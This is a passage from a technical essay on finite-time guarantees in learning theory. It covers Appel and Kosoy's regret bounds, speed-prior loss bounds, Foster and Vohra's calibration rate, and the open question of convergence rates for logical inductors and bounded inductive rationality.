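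Appel and Kosoy later combined their market with a general rule for choosing actions. They had to deal with a new problem first. Suppose the true model guarantees at least 0.7 points, the environment always pays 0.8, and the forecast is 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so its error is zero, but an agent that relies on it will be disappointed in every round. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the forecast rewards are too high. With probability at least 1 − δ, this keeps the total overestimate after T rounds below

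α = √T · ( 2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) ).

The rule for choosing actions uses a *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure introduced by Dylan Foster and colleagues for ordinary models. Some models are so close to the current forecast that the agent's actions would hardly help to tell them apart. The coefficient dec(ε) is roughly the regret the agent risks against such models, where ε is how close they are, if it chooses its actions as well as possible. The agent's regret is then at most

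2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / T ).

Suppose dec(ε) equals ε, with a million models, a million rounds and δ = 0.001. The three terms are then about 9,300, 5,400 and 2,000, so the agent loses at most about 17,000 points out of a possible million.

Conversely, if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, then no algorithm can keep its regret within a constant times T^q for any q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power, and forecasting is possible with sublinear error, then some algorithm achieves this bound for some q below 1. Together, these results separate the problems that have a power-law rate from those that don't, which a limit theorem does not do.

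For tasks with S states and A actions that restart after H steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T restarts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). They don't claim that their algorithm is efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could also achieve regret of order √T. The restarts also rule out lasting traps. The model allows the same outcomes in every round, so nothing the agent does in one round can reduce what it could guarantee in later ones.

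Regret bounds are the usual form of guarantee in the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme on AI alignment that Kosoy developed after the thread. This fits the prediction she made there about cumulative bounds. In adversarial problems, researchers usually measure regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy point out that for some tasks of H steps, this regret must grow exponentially with H, so they instead compare the agent with what it could have guaranteed.

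### Two other routes to a finite bound

Solomonoff induction already had a total error bound, but it can't be computed. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a computable version in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). A *speed prior*, an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In their version, a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to print the data contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t.

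The dominance argument for M carries over with one change. If a program prints the first n bits of a sequence within n^k steps, it contributes at least 2^(−ℓ) · n^(−k). As with M, this limits the number of mistakes, which in the first n bits is at most

ℓ + k · log₂ n.

For ℓ = 1,000, k = 2 and a million bits, the bound is about 1,040. Filan, Leike and Hutter prove a similar logarithmic bound for data sampled from distributions that an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. Their predictor is computable, though the general method takes doubly exponential time.

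Here a finite-time result grew directly out of an older theorem about an uncomputable predictor, but the older theorem already had an explicit bound. The case is therefore a better precedent for extending total error bounds than for turning pure limits into rates. The new bound also grows with n, so it allows mistakes to continue forever. A mistake can still be delayed until a program halts, because simulating the program one step at a time is fast.

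Calibration is another property whose best-known theorem sounds like a limit result. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can become well calibrated on any sequence of bits, even if an opponent chooses each bit after seeing all the earlier forecasts. The forecaster has to use some randomness, because otherwise the opponent could work out the next forecast and choose 1 whenever it is below one half and 0 otherwise.

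Despite its title, the paper yields a rate. For each probability the forecaster uses, take the difference between the number of 1s that followed and the number expected, then add up the sizes of these differences. After T forecasts the total is of order T^(2/3). The exponent comes from balancing two errors. If the forecaster uses m evenly spaced probabilities, rounding can add an error of order T/m. Each probability is used about T/m times, so chance adds an error of order √(T/m) to each, or √(mT) altogether. The two errors are equal when m is T^(1/3). For a million forecasts, that means 100 probabilities and a total error of order 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast.

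This rate holds for every sequence because the forecaster learns each bit before making its next forecast. Logical inductors have a much weaker calibration theorem because the reasoner may not learn whether a sentence is true until long after it has assigned probabilities to many others.

### Logical induction after 2016

Nobody appears to have published a convergence rate for logical inductors as of October 2026. LIA's bound on winnings implies one, but only for claims already proved to be mutually exclusive.

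The later work on markets doesn't close this gap. If a deductive process settled each day's sentence before the next day's prices were set, the argument for Appel and Kosoy's market would carry over, and a bettor who had found a good pattern could reinvest every day. But a reasoner would then have little need to predict what will be proved, since it could wait a day to find out. The argument also fails when proofs take longer and longer.

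The most direct extension of logical induction to decisions is also asymptotic. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed it in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). An agent faces a sequence of decisions, some of which may depend on facts it can't compute in time, such as remote digits of π. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It draws on competing hypotheses, each of which supplies a recommended option and a promised reward.

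Their criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent may ignore it only after tests in which the rewards fall further and further short of the hypothesis's predictions. Agents that satisfy the criterion learn, for example, to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff. But both parts are tail properties, like the logical induction criterion.

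As with LIA, the construction offers slightly more than the criterion requires. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer build their agent as an auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. All the hypotheses also receive small allowances, so that none is permanently too poor to bid. The winning bid is the agent's estimate of its reward. Since no hypothesis can bid more than it has, the total of the winning bids can exceed the total reward by no more than the allowances paid out so far. If the allowances total √T after T rounds, the agent overestimates its reward by at most 0.001 per round, on average, over the first million rounds.

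This limits only how far the agent's rewards fall short of its own estimates. An agent can have accurate estimates and still overlook a much better option if the hypothesis recommending it hasn't yet saved enough to win the auction. How long that takes depends on how the agent divides the allowances among the hypotheses, so here too a useful rate would depend on which hypotheses the agent favors first.
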